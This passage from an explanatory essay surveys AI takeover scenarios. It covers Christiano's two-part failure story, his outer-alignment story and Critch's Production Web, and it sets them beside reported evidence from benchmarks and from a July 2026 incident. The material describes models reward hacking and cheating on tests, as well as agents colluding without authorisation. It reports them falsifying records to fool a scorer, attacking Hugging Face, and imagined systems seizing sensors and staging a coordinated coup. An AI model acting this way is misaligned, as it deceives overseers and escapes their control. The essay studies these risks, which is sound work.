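The system's score has risen fivefold, but the city has more crime than before. The system was always optimising that score, and honest police work used to be the easiest way to raise it.

The city would have had little warning. While the cost of suppression falls from 20 to 11, the system's behaviour doesn't change. When the cost reaches 9, the system stops preventing crime altogether, and its score rises only from 10 to about 11. A real police force would probably change more gradually, since some crimes are easier to prevent and some victims harder to frighten than others.

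Repairing the proxy is also awkward. Suppose the city hires inspectors who make suppression so risky that it costs 20 again. The system goes back to preventing 10 crimes, so actual crime falls from 100 to 90. But reported crime rises from 50 to 90, and the mayor who hired the inspectors has to explain an apparent crime wave to voters.

### Repairs that work for a while

Christiano expects people to notice and fix many of these problems, and he expects badly aligned systems to be very useful in the meantime. He compares them to an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. She may still work hard and come up with good ideas, because that usually earns a good review. If she fakes her figures one week and her manager finds out the next, he can start judging her on monthly results instead.

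AI developers can make the same kind of repair by penalising a system for anything that later looks bad. This works on every failure they have seen so far. The remaining failures take longer to detect or are more elaborate than the earlier ones, so a good record is weak evidence that the next failure will be small.

Filan asked why people would do something as "transparently silly" as making repeated repairs that leave the underlying danger in place. Christiano replied that it might not look silly. If an employee has never done anything wrong, and her manager would surely discover any misconduct within five years, it's a hard empirical question whether she could do anything terrible. People could keep disagreeing about it until it was too late. They might also be vaguely worried about the whole arrangement but have no clear alternative to demand. A company that considered stopping could say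 that somebody else would carry on and do it worse.

He also explained how an AI might learn the wrong lesson from a repair. Suppose an AI that runs warehouses falsifies the delivery records its developers use to train it. The developers find out and add the episode to the training data as an example of bad behaviour. That data would fit two lessons, and the AI may learn either one: not to falsify records, or, if it does falsify them, never to let the correction get back to the data centre.

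The repairs eventually become too complicated for people. Christiano points out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AI systems will have seen far more data about their own fields than any human has, will think very quickly, and will be very numerous. People now often have to understand a field quite well before they can use AI in it, but AI may take over that work too. In part one, machines take over the job of improving the proxies, and they too learn by trial and error to pursue something measurable, though perhaps measured over a longer period. In the police example, the inspectors might be AI systems that score well if nobody complains about the police for five years. In the end, millions of systems resist large reforms because the reforms would lower their scores.

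There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense it, and there might be populist movements for reform, but Christiano expects most of them to be poorly directed. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. This competitive pressure is one cause among several here, whereas it is the main cause of disaster in the Production Web scenario. People would in fact be getting richer for a while, so thoughtful observers could disagree about whether the situation was good. Christiano's scenario doesn't require human extinction. He writes that by the time humanity spreads through the stars, its present values are one force among many, and not a particularly strong one.

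### "Another (outer) alignment failure story"

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* begins similarly but ends much more violently. AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, give investment advice, and design weapons and new AI systems. Soon people can't judge this work by looking at it, because they don't know why one robot design is better than another or how a battle between billions of drones would go. So they judge it by results. Customers like the products, investment accounts grow, and American cities survive the war games.

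Some of the results are fake. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when he tries to withdraw it. An automated factory and its auditors together fabricate excellent quarterly results. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt the communications so that everything there seems fine.

These problems are easy to fix. Developers heavily penalise advisers for any fraud discovered later, and they train the factory on the corrected accounts. The army checks on the city by satellite. People then audit the auditors, record their email in case somebody threatens them, and install hundreds of cameras so that no one can hide an attack by disabling a single camera. When drones can rob and kidnap people without anyone knowing who sent them, new regulations and surveillance make the attacks traceable. The cities are safe,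 although no human really understands what keeps them that way.

For some time, people could still shut everything down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People also have beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

Then people stop learning anything from the checks. A watchdog AI trained to find dangers can always produce a frightening story, and people can't tell which stories are true. A sceptical AI auditor always finds a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way humans would understand, while an ordinary auditor finds nothing. When inspectors take a factory apart, they don't recognise the machinery and have to ask another AI whether the factory makes household goods or weapons.

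By now the machines' real goal is to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. This protects people until controlling the reports becomes easier than avoiding the problems. The machines then break into sensors, or destroy them too quickly for anyone to detect, and seize the data centres. They permanently replace the training data with perfect news and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, leaving humans dead or completely powerless.

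The earlier repairs help explain this ending. Forecasting systems would have detected any plan that led to a visible catastrophe, and people would have prevented it, but they have no such protection against a catastrophe that does not appear in the reports.

One reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't expose the plot in return for a large reward. Christiano answered that people would train systems to explain such risks, so the story works only if humans couldn't understand the explanation. The final plan must not look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out everything that could go wrong. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his real expectations. He thinks AI systems would more likely have time to help solve the alignment problem first.

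Christiano also has to explain why so many competing AI systems would act together. He doesn't think they are all on the same side, and companies' systems compete for customers throughout the story. But he suggests that many of them would score well if humans were permanently deceived, and so would tend to bring that about, whether or not they made an explicit agreement. This depends on the systems having similar goals. To keep the story simple, Christiano made their goals natural extensions of the training objectives, and he considers that one of the story's least realistic features.

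### The sensory window

Clarke and Martin distinguish part one from the later story by what they call the "sensory window", the set of measurements a system receives about the world, which might include human feedback, camera feeds, unemployment figures and approval ratings. Training favours systems that make these measurements look good. If the window covers almost everything people care about, it is hard for a system to do this without also making the world fairly good. If the window has large gaps, the system can do great harm in areas that aren't measured.

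Clarke and Martin think that part one has a wide, well-defined window and the later story a narrower one, which affects whether people survive. It would be hard to kill everyone without the deaths showing up in a wide window, so they give perhaps even odds that the systems in part one leave some humans alone, though mostly powerless. They think this is much less likely in the later story. The even odds are their own guess, as Christiano's post gives no such figure.

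A narrow window also makes the point of no return come earlier, because even a less capable system can take control without the measurements revealing it. It makes warning shots more likely or more severe, since systems have no reason to avoid accidents that their measurements miss. Clarke and Martin assume that people start using the systems before the systems are clever enough to realise that an accident would get them switched off. They infer that the later story needs stronger competitive pressure or faster progress than part one, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why people ignored the additional warnings.

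The idea of a window is useful, but the two texts don't fit this ranking very well. Clarke and Martin warn that they may have misinterpreted other people's scenarios. In part one, the systems pursue crude measures such as profits and complaints. In the later story, people watch the machines with satellites and hundreds of cameras. The later story seems to have the wider window, yet it's the one in which the machines kill people. The difference may have more to do with whether the machines can seize the sensors, because even a very wide window protects people only while seizing the sensors is harder than scoring well on what they measure.

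### AI systems that game their scores

Both stories assume that AI systems will pursue the score rather than the task when the two differ. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and current systems do it often.

METR (2026), which tests AI models, ran into the problem in June when it tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs or broke the rules. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

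METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It could still judge from other evidence that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, but the cheating made METR's main measure of ability nearly useless for this model.

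METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, which resembles, on a small scale, the factory colluding with its auditors.

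METR couldn't compare each cheating attempt with what the model would have achieved honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure the gap between the score and the real result. The researchers gave seven AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) data to analyse and a public test to score well on. They planted a shortcut in the public test that would not work on a second, hidden test.

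In one task, the agent must predict a number for each record in a table. Part of the number follows from the other columns, and part is a fixed amount for the record's source, such as a user or device. The training data and the public test share the same sources, so the agent can look up each source's past average. The hidden test contains only new sources, which have no past averages to look up.

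Two language models judged the runs and found reward hacking in 57.1% of them. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the tasks where agents predicted a number, the hidden error was typically about 1.0 higher than the public error in the runs judged to be hacking, and only about 0.01 higher in the others. But the judges had seen the hidden results, so this comparison is partly circular.

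Some of these runs may be more innocent than the headline figure suggests. In half of them, the researchers told the agent only to get the best score, and looking up a user's past average is a sensible method if the same users will come back. The other half are better evidence, because the researchers explicitly warned the agents against such shortcuts and the hacking rate fell by only 6.2 percentage points, to 54.0%. Most of the agents also showed, in the large majority of their hacking runs, that they had recognised the shortcut.

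Prasad and colleagues also found something like the change in difficulty in the police example. The overall hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 records to 47.9% with 100,000. They suggest that agents cheat less when more data makes it easier to find an honest solution. The exception was the task with the repeated sources, where looking up the answer presumably stayed easier than solving the task honestly, however much data there was.

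More capable systems may find more shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, used coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more. *CheatBench* (2026), by Phan, Yang and colleagues, tested nine current agents on ten kinds of work, most of which included clues to a forbidden answer. The overall cheating rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. On a matched set of tasks, three newer models found more of the clues than two older ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and acted on a larger share of those they found.

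In one case, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for a manager who wanted to assess its abilities. After a checking program rejected seven designs, Claude found a file containing a colleague's work. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the file because that would misrepresent its abilities, then opened it in the next step.

### From test scores to institutions

These experiments support the first step of Christiano's argument, that systems trained to score well will often take a shortcut when it is easier than doing the task as intended. They don't show that such systems would gain control of a police force or a government. The experiments use short tasks, and the people running them know what an honest result would look like, whereas institutions last for decades and face scrutiny from courts, journalists and rivals with reasons to expose false figures. But a city has no hidden test that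 records every crime, so some gaming that a laboratory would catch could go unnoticed.

Christiano accepts much of the objection that part one merely describes what companies and politicians already do. He writes that in the short term the process wouldn't look very different from corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably argue about whether the machines' purposes were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Clarke and Martin also say that the scenario isn't a big departure from the present. One of their readers pointed out that people once had similar fears about Standard Oil, IBM and the A&P grocery stores, and that competition and innovation usually stop one company from taking over.

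The resemblance to familiar failures doesn't show that the new ones would stay as small. The people who fake figures today aren't much cleverer than the people who check them, and they need help from colleagues who can refuse or tell a journalist. Christiano told Filan to imagine ten bad employees for every human, doing almost all the important thinking and running most of the armies that matter. An institution would be much harder to correct if nearly everyone who understood its figures had a reason to keep them false.

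Firms and voters can correct a bad proxy. Governments already supplement police figures with surveys that ask random samples of people whether they have been victims of crime. In the police example, such a survey could expose the suppressed reports within a year. Christiano answers that AI systems would eventually run the survey too. This is a problem only if the AI running the survey would also gain from hiding the truth, or if the police system could manipulate it. Both of his stories assume that independent checks eventually fail in some such way, and the experiments haven't tested that assumption. Clarke and Martin use the term "hackability" of alignment for how far such fixes can go.

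AI developers can apparently make corrections as well. On the nine kinds of work where Phan and colleagues measured cheating directly, Claude Opus 5 cheated at an average rate of 48.8%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 at about 11%. This drop counts against the idea that gaming must get worse as models get better. But it could also be the change that METR worried about, in which a model learns to avoid getting caught. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted. When agents said they suspected a test of their honesty, though, they didn't cheat any less. A model trying to hide its dishonesty would presumably have cheated less in those cases, so this is a little evidence against concealment.

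## What failure looks like, part two: influence-seeking systems and a sudden breakdown

Part two of *What failure looks like* begins in the same world as part one, where AI systems do much of the work of companies and governments. Some of these systems seek influence rather than pursue the targets their owners set, and they behave well because that is currently the best way to gain it. When it no longer is, many of them turn against people at about the same time. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang".

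Christiano's examples of existing influence-seekers are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. If one appears in a large system and nothing holds it back, it tends to expand until it dominates the system. He worries that machine learning will produce many more of them.

### From training to breakdown

His argument has six steps.

1. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. As AI improves, some of these policies will understand the world well enough to plan.
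2. A policy that wants influence will score well, because good scores bring influence.
3. People try to favour systems that seem nice and straightforward. This makes seeming nice the best strategy for an influence-seeker, which will game whatever test people use.
4. The systems make themselves useful, and society comes to depend on them. People can no longer check so much complicated work themselves, so they build automated overseers. Training selects the overseers in the same way, and some of them may want influence too.
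5. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Recovery probably first becomes impossible during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.
6. Some systems stop cooperating. Their failures disrupt others, frightened people make things worse, and more systems follow.

The breakdown might look like an ordinary disaster while it is happening. A country can rebuild after a power failure, but after this breakdown people would face powerful systems that try to keep the influence they have gained and are probably too sophisticated to remove.

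In the bloodless version, automated forces first ignore an order from military leaders. The government panics and tries to respond, but its police and ministries run on similar systems, which also ignore orders. Influence-seekers could also win by operating legally or by manipulating people.

### Why training might produce influence-seekers

The second step can sound circular. A reader of *What failure looks like* objected that training rewards whatever raises the score, so it is unclear why a system's desire for influence would matter. Christiano replied with the example of a system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It can work out that it needs a good score now to get paperclips later, so it scores well and training keeps it. The desire for paperclips was never rewarded directly, but it survived because it led to behaviour that scored well. Almost any other long-term goal could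 survive in the same way.

This is inner misalignment, and it makes the system harder to predict than the police force in part one. The force wanted a low figure for reported crime, so anyone who knew how the figure was calculated could guess where the force would cheat. The paperclip system's score is almost no help in predicting what the system will do once it no longer needs the score.

Christiano gives one reason to be scared and one to be reassured. He is scared because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while only a narrow range of goals match what people intended. If training picked capable policies at random, it would probably pick one without the intended goal.

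But training modifies successful policies a little at a time rather than picking policies at random. This is reassuring because an early system may be roughly doing the right thing while any scheme it could think of would still be too clumsy to improve its score. Later versions would then develop from a system that was already trying to help.

The reassurance is incomplete because systems will eventually be able to scheme well. If a system still has an imperfect idea of what people want by then, training can raise its score just as well by making the system slightly more interested in influence as by improving that idea. A lot therefore depends on whether a system fully grasps its intended goal before it becomes good at scheming.

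Christiano says he doesn't know how often influence-seekers would appear. He finds it very plausible that they would appear by default, and possible but less likely that they would appear almost every time even if people made a concerted effort to prevent it.

Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation. An honest system only has to work out what its overseers want, but a schemer also has to keep track of its own plans. Developers could then discourage scheming by penalising systems for using more computation than they need. Kulveit didn't know whether this would keep working as systems became more capable. It would presumably do little if scheming took up only a tiny share of a system's computation.

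Christiano compares attempts to remove influence-seekers to an immune system. These attempts work only while whoever is removing the influence-seekers understands more than they do. Once that advantage is gone, the influence-seekers can avoid detection and perhaps take over the immune system.

### Why the systems would turn together

In his talk on how misalignment could lead to takeover, Christiano said that one misbehaving AI generally wouldn't be a problem in this world. Other systems would oppose it or report it to people, who could correct it. The danger is that takeover becomes worthwhile for all the systems at once.

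For example, suppose continued cooperation is worth 10 to a system, a successful takeover is worth 100, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. On average, an attempt is then worth more than cooperation only if its chance of success is above 10%. At 5%, an attempt is worth 5, so the system cooperates. If a war breaks out and raises the chance to 15%, an attempt is worth 15, and the system defects.

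The war hasn't changed the system's goals, and a takeover attempt would still fail 85% of the time. But all systems with the same values and information reach the point of attempting a takeover at the same moment.

Now suppose there are ten different systems, to which cooperation is worth 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 80. The first defects when the chance of success exceeds 8%, the second when it exceeds 16%, and the last when it exceeds 80%. When the war raises the chance of success to 15%, only the first system defects. The other nine are still cooperating and can help to stop it, and people have had a warning. If the ten systems had been copies of one model, none would have been left to help. Similarity can therefore make a collection of well-behaved systems more dangerous, even if no single one of them is very powerful.

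The chance of success, treated as fixed so far, would depend on how many systems joined in. Suppose there are 100 identical systems, each one that joins adds half a percentage point to the chance of success, and a system does better to join only if that chance is above 10%. A system acting alone has a 0.5% chance, so it does better to keep cooperating with humans. If all of them act, the chance is 50%, so each does better to join. Both situations are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each system expects the others to do. A system will join if it expects more than 20 to take part, including itself. If a crisis doubles what each participant adds, that threshold falls from 20 to 10.

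Christiano compares the breakdown to a human revolt or coup. A few systems start behaving strangely, and others join in because they take this as a sign that people are losing control. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer early defectors it takes to set one off. He considers these outcomes fairly plausible, with probabilities in the tens of percent, but not very likely.

### Would powerful systems risk what they have?

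Richard Ngo objected in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another and prevent it. He pointed out that society probably couldn't recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day either, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely.

Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that influence-seeking systems might expect people to take their influence back eventually. The systems might also expect to seize human property during the chaos, or to receive more power from people desperate for help with the crisis. These considerations move the dividing line in the invented example.

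| Situation | Value of cooperating | System defects above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 10% |
| System already has a lot of influence (Ngo) | 40 | 40% |
| System expects people to take its influence back (Wei Dai) | 4 | 4% |

In the last case, the system would defect at a 5% chance of success, without any crisis. A government that announced plans to rein in its AI systems could therefore provoke the defection it feared. All of this assumes that the systems care only about the average result, and a cautious system would defect only at better odds.

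Wei Dai also doubted that a joint defection needs much coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders turned on the central government without any strong agreement among themselves. He thinks today's leaders don't launch coups mainly because a coup wouldn't let them do much more than they already can. Ngo answered that it depends on how powerful the systems are. He thinks it would be difficult for enough of them to coordinate against the rest if each is about as powerful as a company, but fairly easy if each is as powerful as a country.

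Ngo reread the post about a year later and became less confident in the scenario. He had remembered it as containing examples of what influence-seeking systems would do, but found it "all very vague". Christiano doesn't say whether the systems would need to control armies, or only power and transport, to make recovery impossible. He also doesn't say how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from shutting them down one by one. The criticism is fair, because the selection argument explains why such systems might exist, but the post only sketches the breakdown.

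### What good behaviour can prove

In the example, an influence-seeking system with a 5% chance of success behaves exactly like a loyal one, so a spotless record is weak evidence of loyalty. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that it involves many separate systems.

The record would be stronger evidence if influence-seekers sometimes misjudged their chances. Suppose a thousand of them existed, and each had a 1% chance per year of striking too early. People would see about ten failed attempts a year, so several years without one would be good evidence that there weren't that many influence-seekers. Christiano's argument depends on them being patient and judging their chances accurately, but the first systems clever enough to scheme may not do either.

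However, developers could accidentally destroy this evidence. A listener at Christiano's talk asked whether AI systems might first take over a single country, such as North Korea. He said he would be surprised by anything that dramatic, but that small local failures could be a great source of evidence. The worst response would be to train systems on each failure as an example of what not to do. Like the warehouse AI in part one, they might learn the wrong lesson, that any misbehaviour has to be on a large scale.

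### An armed takeover described in mild words

Readers of part two have disagreed about whether it involves any fighting. Carl Shulman complained in the comments on *What failure looks like* that Christiano's wording systematically misled people about this. By the time of the breakdown, every capable army would be robotic. If the systems running those armies came into conflict with people, the systems would win and could take everything people owned.

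As proof that "influence" had been misunderstood, Shulman quoted a Vox article that took it to mean influence over other people, the sort a founder needs with investors. In the article's version of the scenario, society breaks down and leaves behind machines that are good at persuading people and still give them advice.

Christiano agreed that the article was wrong and that his word choice was partly to blame. He regards control of the military as a central example of influence. He said that part two "really is more like Terminator", and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. In part one, by contrast, he doesn't expect robot armies to be a concern in the short term, because people can probably train systems to avoid anything as blatant as killing.

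Christiano still didn't want to emphasise the armies. He expected people to lose control before machines could beat a united humanity in a clean war, since there are easier ways to fail. He thought a story about such a war might suggest that unity would save us, when it would only buy time. Shulman accepted that control could be lost earlier, but thought readers should know that the story ends with AI systems in control of the means of force.

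Kokotajlo was blunter in a later review of his own work on soft takeoff, where he called a version of part two the most plausible route to disaster. He advised anyone surprised by this to reread part two and ask what terms like "correlated automation failure" were euphemisms for. He said he meant powerful AI systems deciding it was time to join together and launch a coup.

The wording matters because "automation failure" suggests a fault, and engineers deal with faults by adding backups. An identical spare can usually replace a failed pump, but a copy of a system that has decided to defect has probably made the same decision.

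### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked together against their instructions. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

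Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought.

The trouble started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, though they hadn't intended this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

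The agents soon found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they got the answers. So they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

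### Signs of part two

The incident resembles part two in that agents acted together without permission and against people's wishes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. In the invented example, similar systems made the same choice at the same time. The incident suggests that similarity also helps them cooperate once they have found each other.

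The attack also spread in roughly the way Christiano describes. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part until one of them announced a breakthrough, after which the share quickly rose to more than 90%. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group to cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers.

Some agents tried to recruit others that had little working time left, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. They told one such agent that it had no chance of a valid score anyway. This matches the table's last row, in which a system with less to lose accepts worse odds.

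There is also some evidence that training can select for behaviour nobody asked for. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI believes the communication began because it had trained agents to cooperate on some other tasks. However, cheating and sending messages are very different from wanting influence for its own sake.

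### Signs of part one

The agents' motive fits part one better. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, much as the police force was trying to get a low figure for reported crime.

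A patient influence-seeker would also have stayed quiet, because it would have seen almost no chance of a lasting takeover. These agents instead attacked an outside company during a test and explained why in written reasoning that OpenAI kept.

Researchers use the word *scheming* for an AI that secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. In the cases the investigators saw, though, the agents always explained this as a way to fool the automated scorer, never people. The false entries they found were small, obvious tests. More skilful ones would have been harder to find, so the true figure could be higher. This shows that agents will falsify records for a score, but it is only weak evidence of scheming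 against humans.

The two readings overlap in places. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. These agents started out pursuing a score and later sought power because it might be useful, so their behavior differed from influence-seeking only in how it began.

Even a system that cares only about its score might join a takeover, as the machines do in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. So we can't predict from the agents' motive in July what more capable agents with the same motive would do.

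### Overseers and recovery

The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reviewing. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They were relying on an overseer that may share the faults of the systems it oversees, which is a small-scale example of the fourth step in Christiano's argument.

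Automated oversight might still have stopped the attack, but it failed at this stage mainly because it wasn't running. OpenAI says that it didn't apply its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these tests, and that the system it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it is plausible given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing.

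Ngo had expected powerful systems to police one another, but these agents did little of that. OpenAI describes some that called the attack unethical and withdrew, and a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data, but there were too few of them to make much difference. However, Ngo was talking about systems with a lot of influence to protect, and these agents had only a test score at stake.

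People recovered control by ordinary means. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then got deep into OpenAI's own research systems before an alert on 19 July led the company to begin shutting down the tests. There was no wider crisis, and society didn't depend on these agents for anything, so the incident isn't a test of the last two steps of Christiano's argument.

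OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot, but the company had already missed smaller ones. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and the agents had built another by 8 July.

OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If such groups stop appearing, it will again be hard to tell whether the agents have improved or only learned to avoid detection.

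## Production Web: automated companies compete until humans are excluded

In the Production Web scenario, companies hand their decisions to AI because their competitors are doing the same. People gradually lose control of the economy and eventually lose the means to live. The machines only have to do business with each other, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to find one another and join forces. Critch tells several versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

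### From management software to a closed economy

Version 1a begins when AI researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing technology companies use it to make management assistants, which study a company's cash flow, work and internal messages, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff by itself and even settle some quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that don't automate heavily begin to fall behind.

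The most automated companies close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively. They begin trading with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers join them, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Critch calls this group of companies a "production web", and together they can keep running without input from outside companies. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

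So far most people are better off, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But banks run by humans are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to purely digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The companies are also hard to take to court, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are getting cheap goods.

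Loosely speaking, each company's objective is to maximise production in its industry. Its true objective is a huge set of numbers that nobody can interpret, which developers tuned early in the boom to produce good business results. By the time people are certain that these objectives conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are too widespread, well defended and bound up with people's basic needs to stop. The companies have less and less reason to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

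In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. The new algorithm writes code from plain-language instructions, and companies use it to automate their engineering, sometimes including the chief technology officer's job. Some of them use the coding software to build automated negotiators, and the same trade among automated companies develops. Later, a company in the web builds management software to decide what to make next.

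Banks and regulators resist more in version 1c. Some banks automate themselves and keep the automated companies as customers. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. But some countries ask for less and attract more of the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

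The ending is the same in all three versions because in each, companies and countries gain by automating faster and lose ground if they don't. Critch writes that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, only that they eventually do. That is a large assumption, since regulators who kept up indefinitely would prevent the ending. The three versions illustrate ways of falling behind, but they don't show that every government must.

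### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wanted to keep one member away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

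A robust process usually has a control loop, which is feedback that corrects departures from its course. In the Production Web, the feedback is lost business. Suppose a company keeps its human managers and loses some customers because it takes a week to close deals that its rivals close in an hour. Whether the company then automates or shrinks while its rivals grow, the economy becomes more automated, even if nobody intends it. Critch warns against thinking of the process as an agent with wishes, and he notes that some robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs) are good. For example, he supports a proposal to make companies compete at finding better ways to regulate AI.

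Critch gives two explanations for the extinction at the end of his stories. He considers them compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body, but they suggest different remedies.

The agent-focused explanation is that many companies and machines destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. The natural remedy is to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing humans aside or killing them. The agent-agnostic explanation is that pressure to produce more gradually removed humans from control and then drove them to extinction. This suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, but says more work is needed to establish what level of pressure would be tolerable in a given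 industry.

If he is right about the competitive pressure, repairing the AI in one company might do little good, because that company could behave better and lose its customers to others that didn't.

### Why would an aligned company stop serving its owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production. He argued that such a company would also automate fully, trade with the web and produce about as efficiently as possible, but it would do so to benefit its shareholders and would hand over the proceeds when they wanted them. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to secure electricity for factories. An aligned chief executive could also explain to the board where things were heading, since it would want to avoid the catastrophe too.

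Another commenter objected that real companies maximise their share price, which isn't the same as benefiting shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live. This is a fair point about existing companies, but such companies are badly aligned with their owners, so it doesn't answer Christiano's question about aligned ones.

Critch answered with a story about a company board overseeing an automated chief executive. At first the board meets with the system regularly and corrects its decisions. Then the board notices that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the system to act without them more and more often. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to proceed. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. The system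 is obedient in the strict sense, since it is following the board's instruction to go faster.

### The boards' dilemma

The boards' position can be written as a game between two companies, A and B. The payoffs below are invented and measure how well each board does by its own standards, with A's payoff first.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps check-ins | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
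| A drops check-ins | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. Each board therefore does better by dropping its check-ins, whatever the other does. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 2, although both could have had 3.

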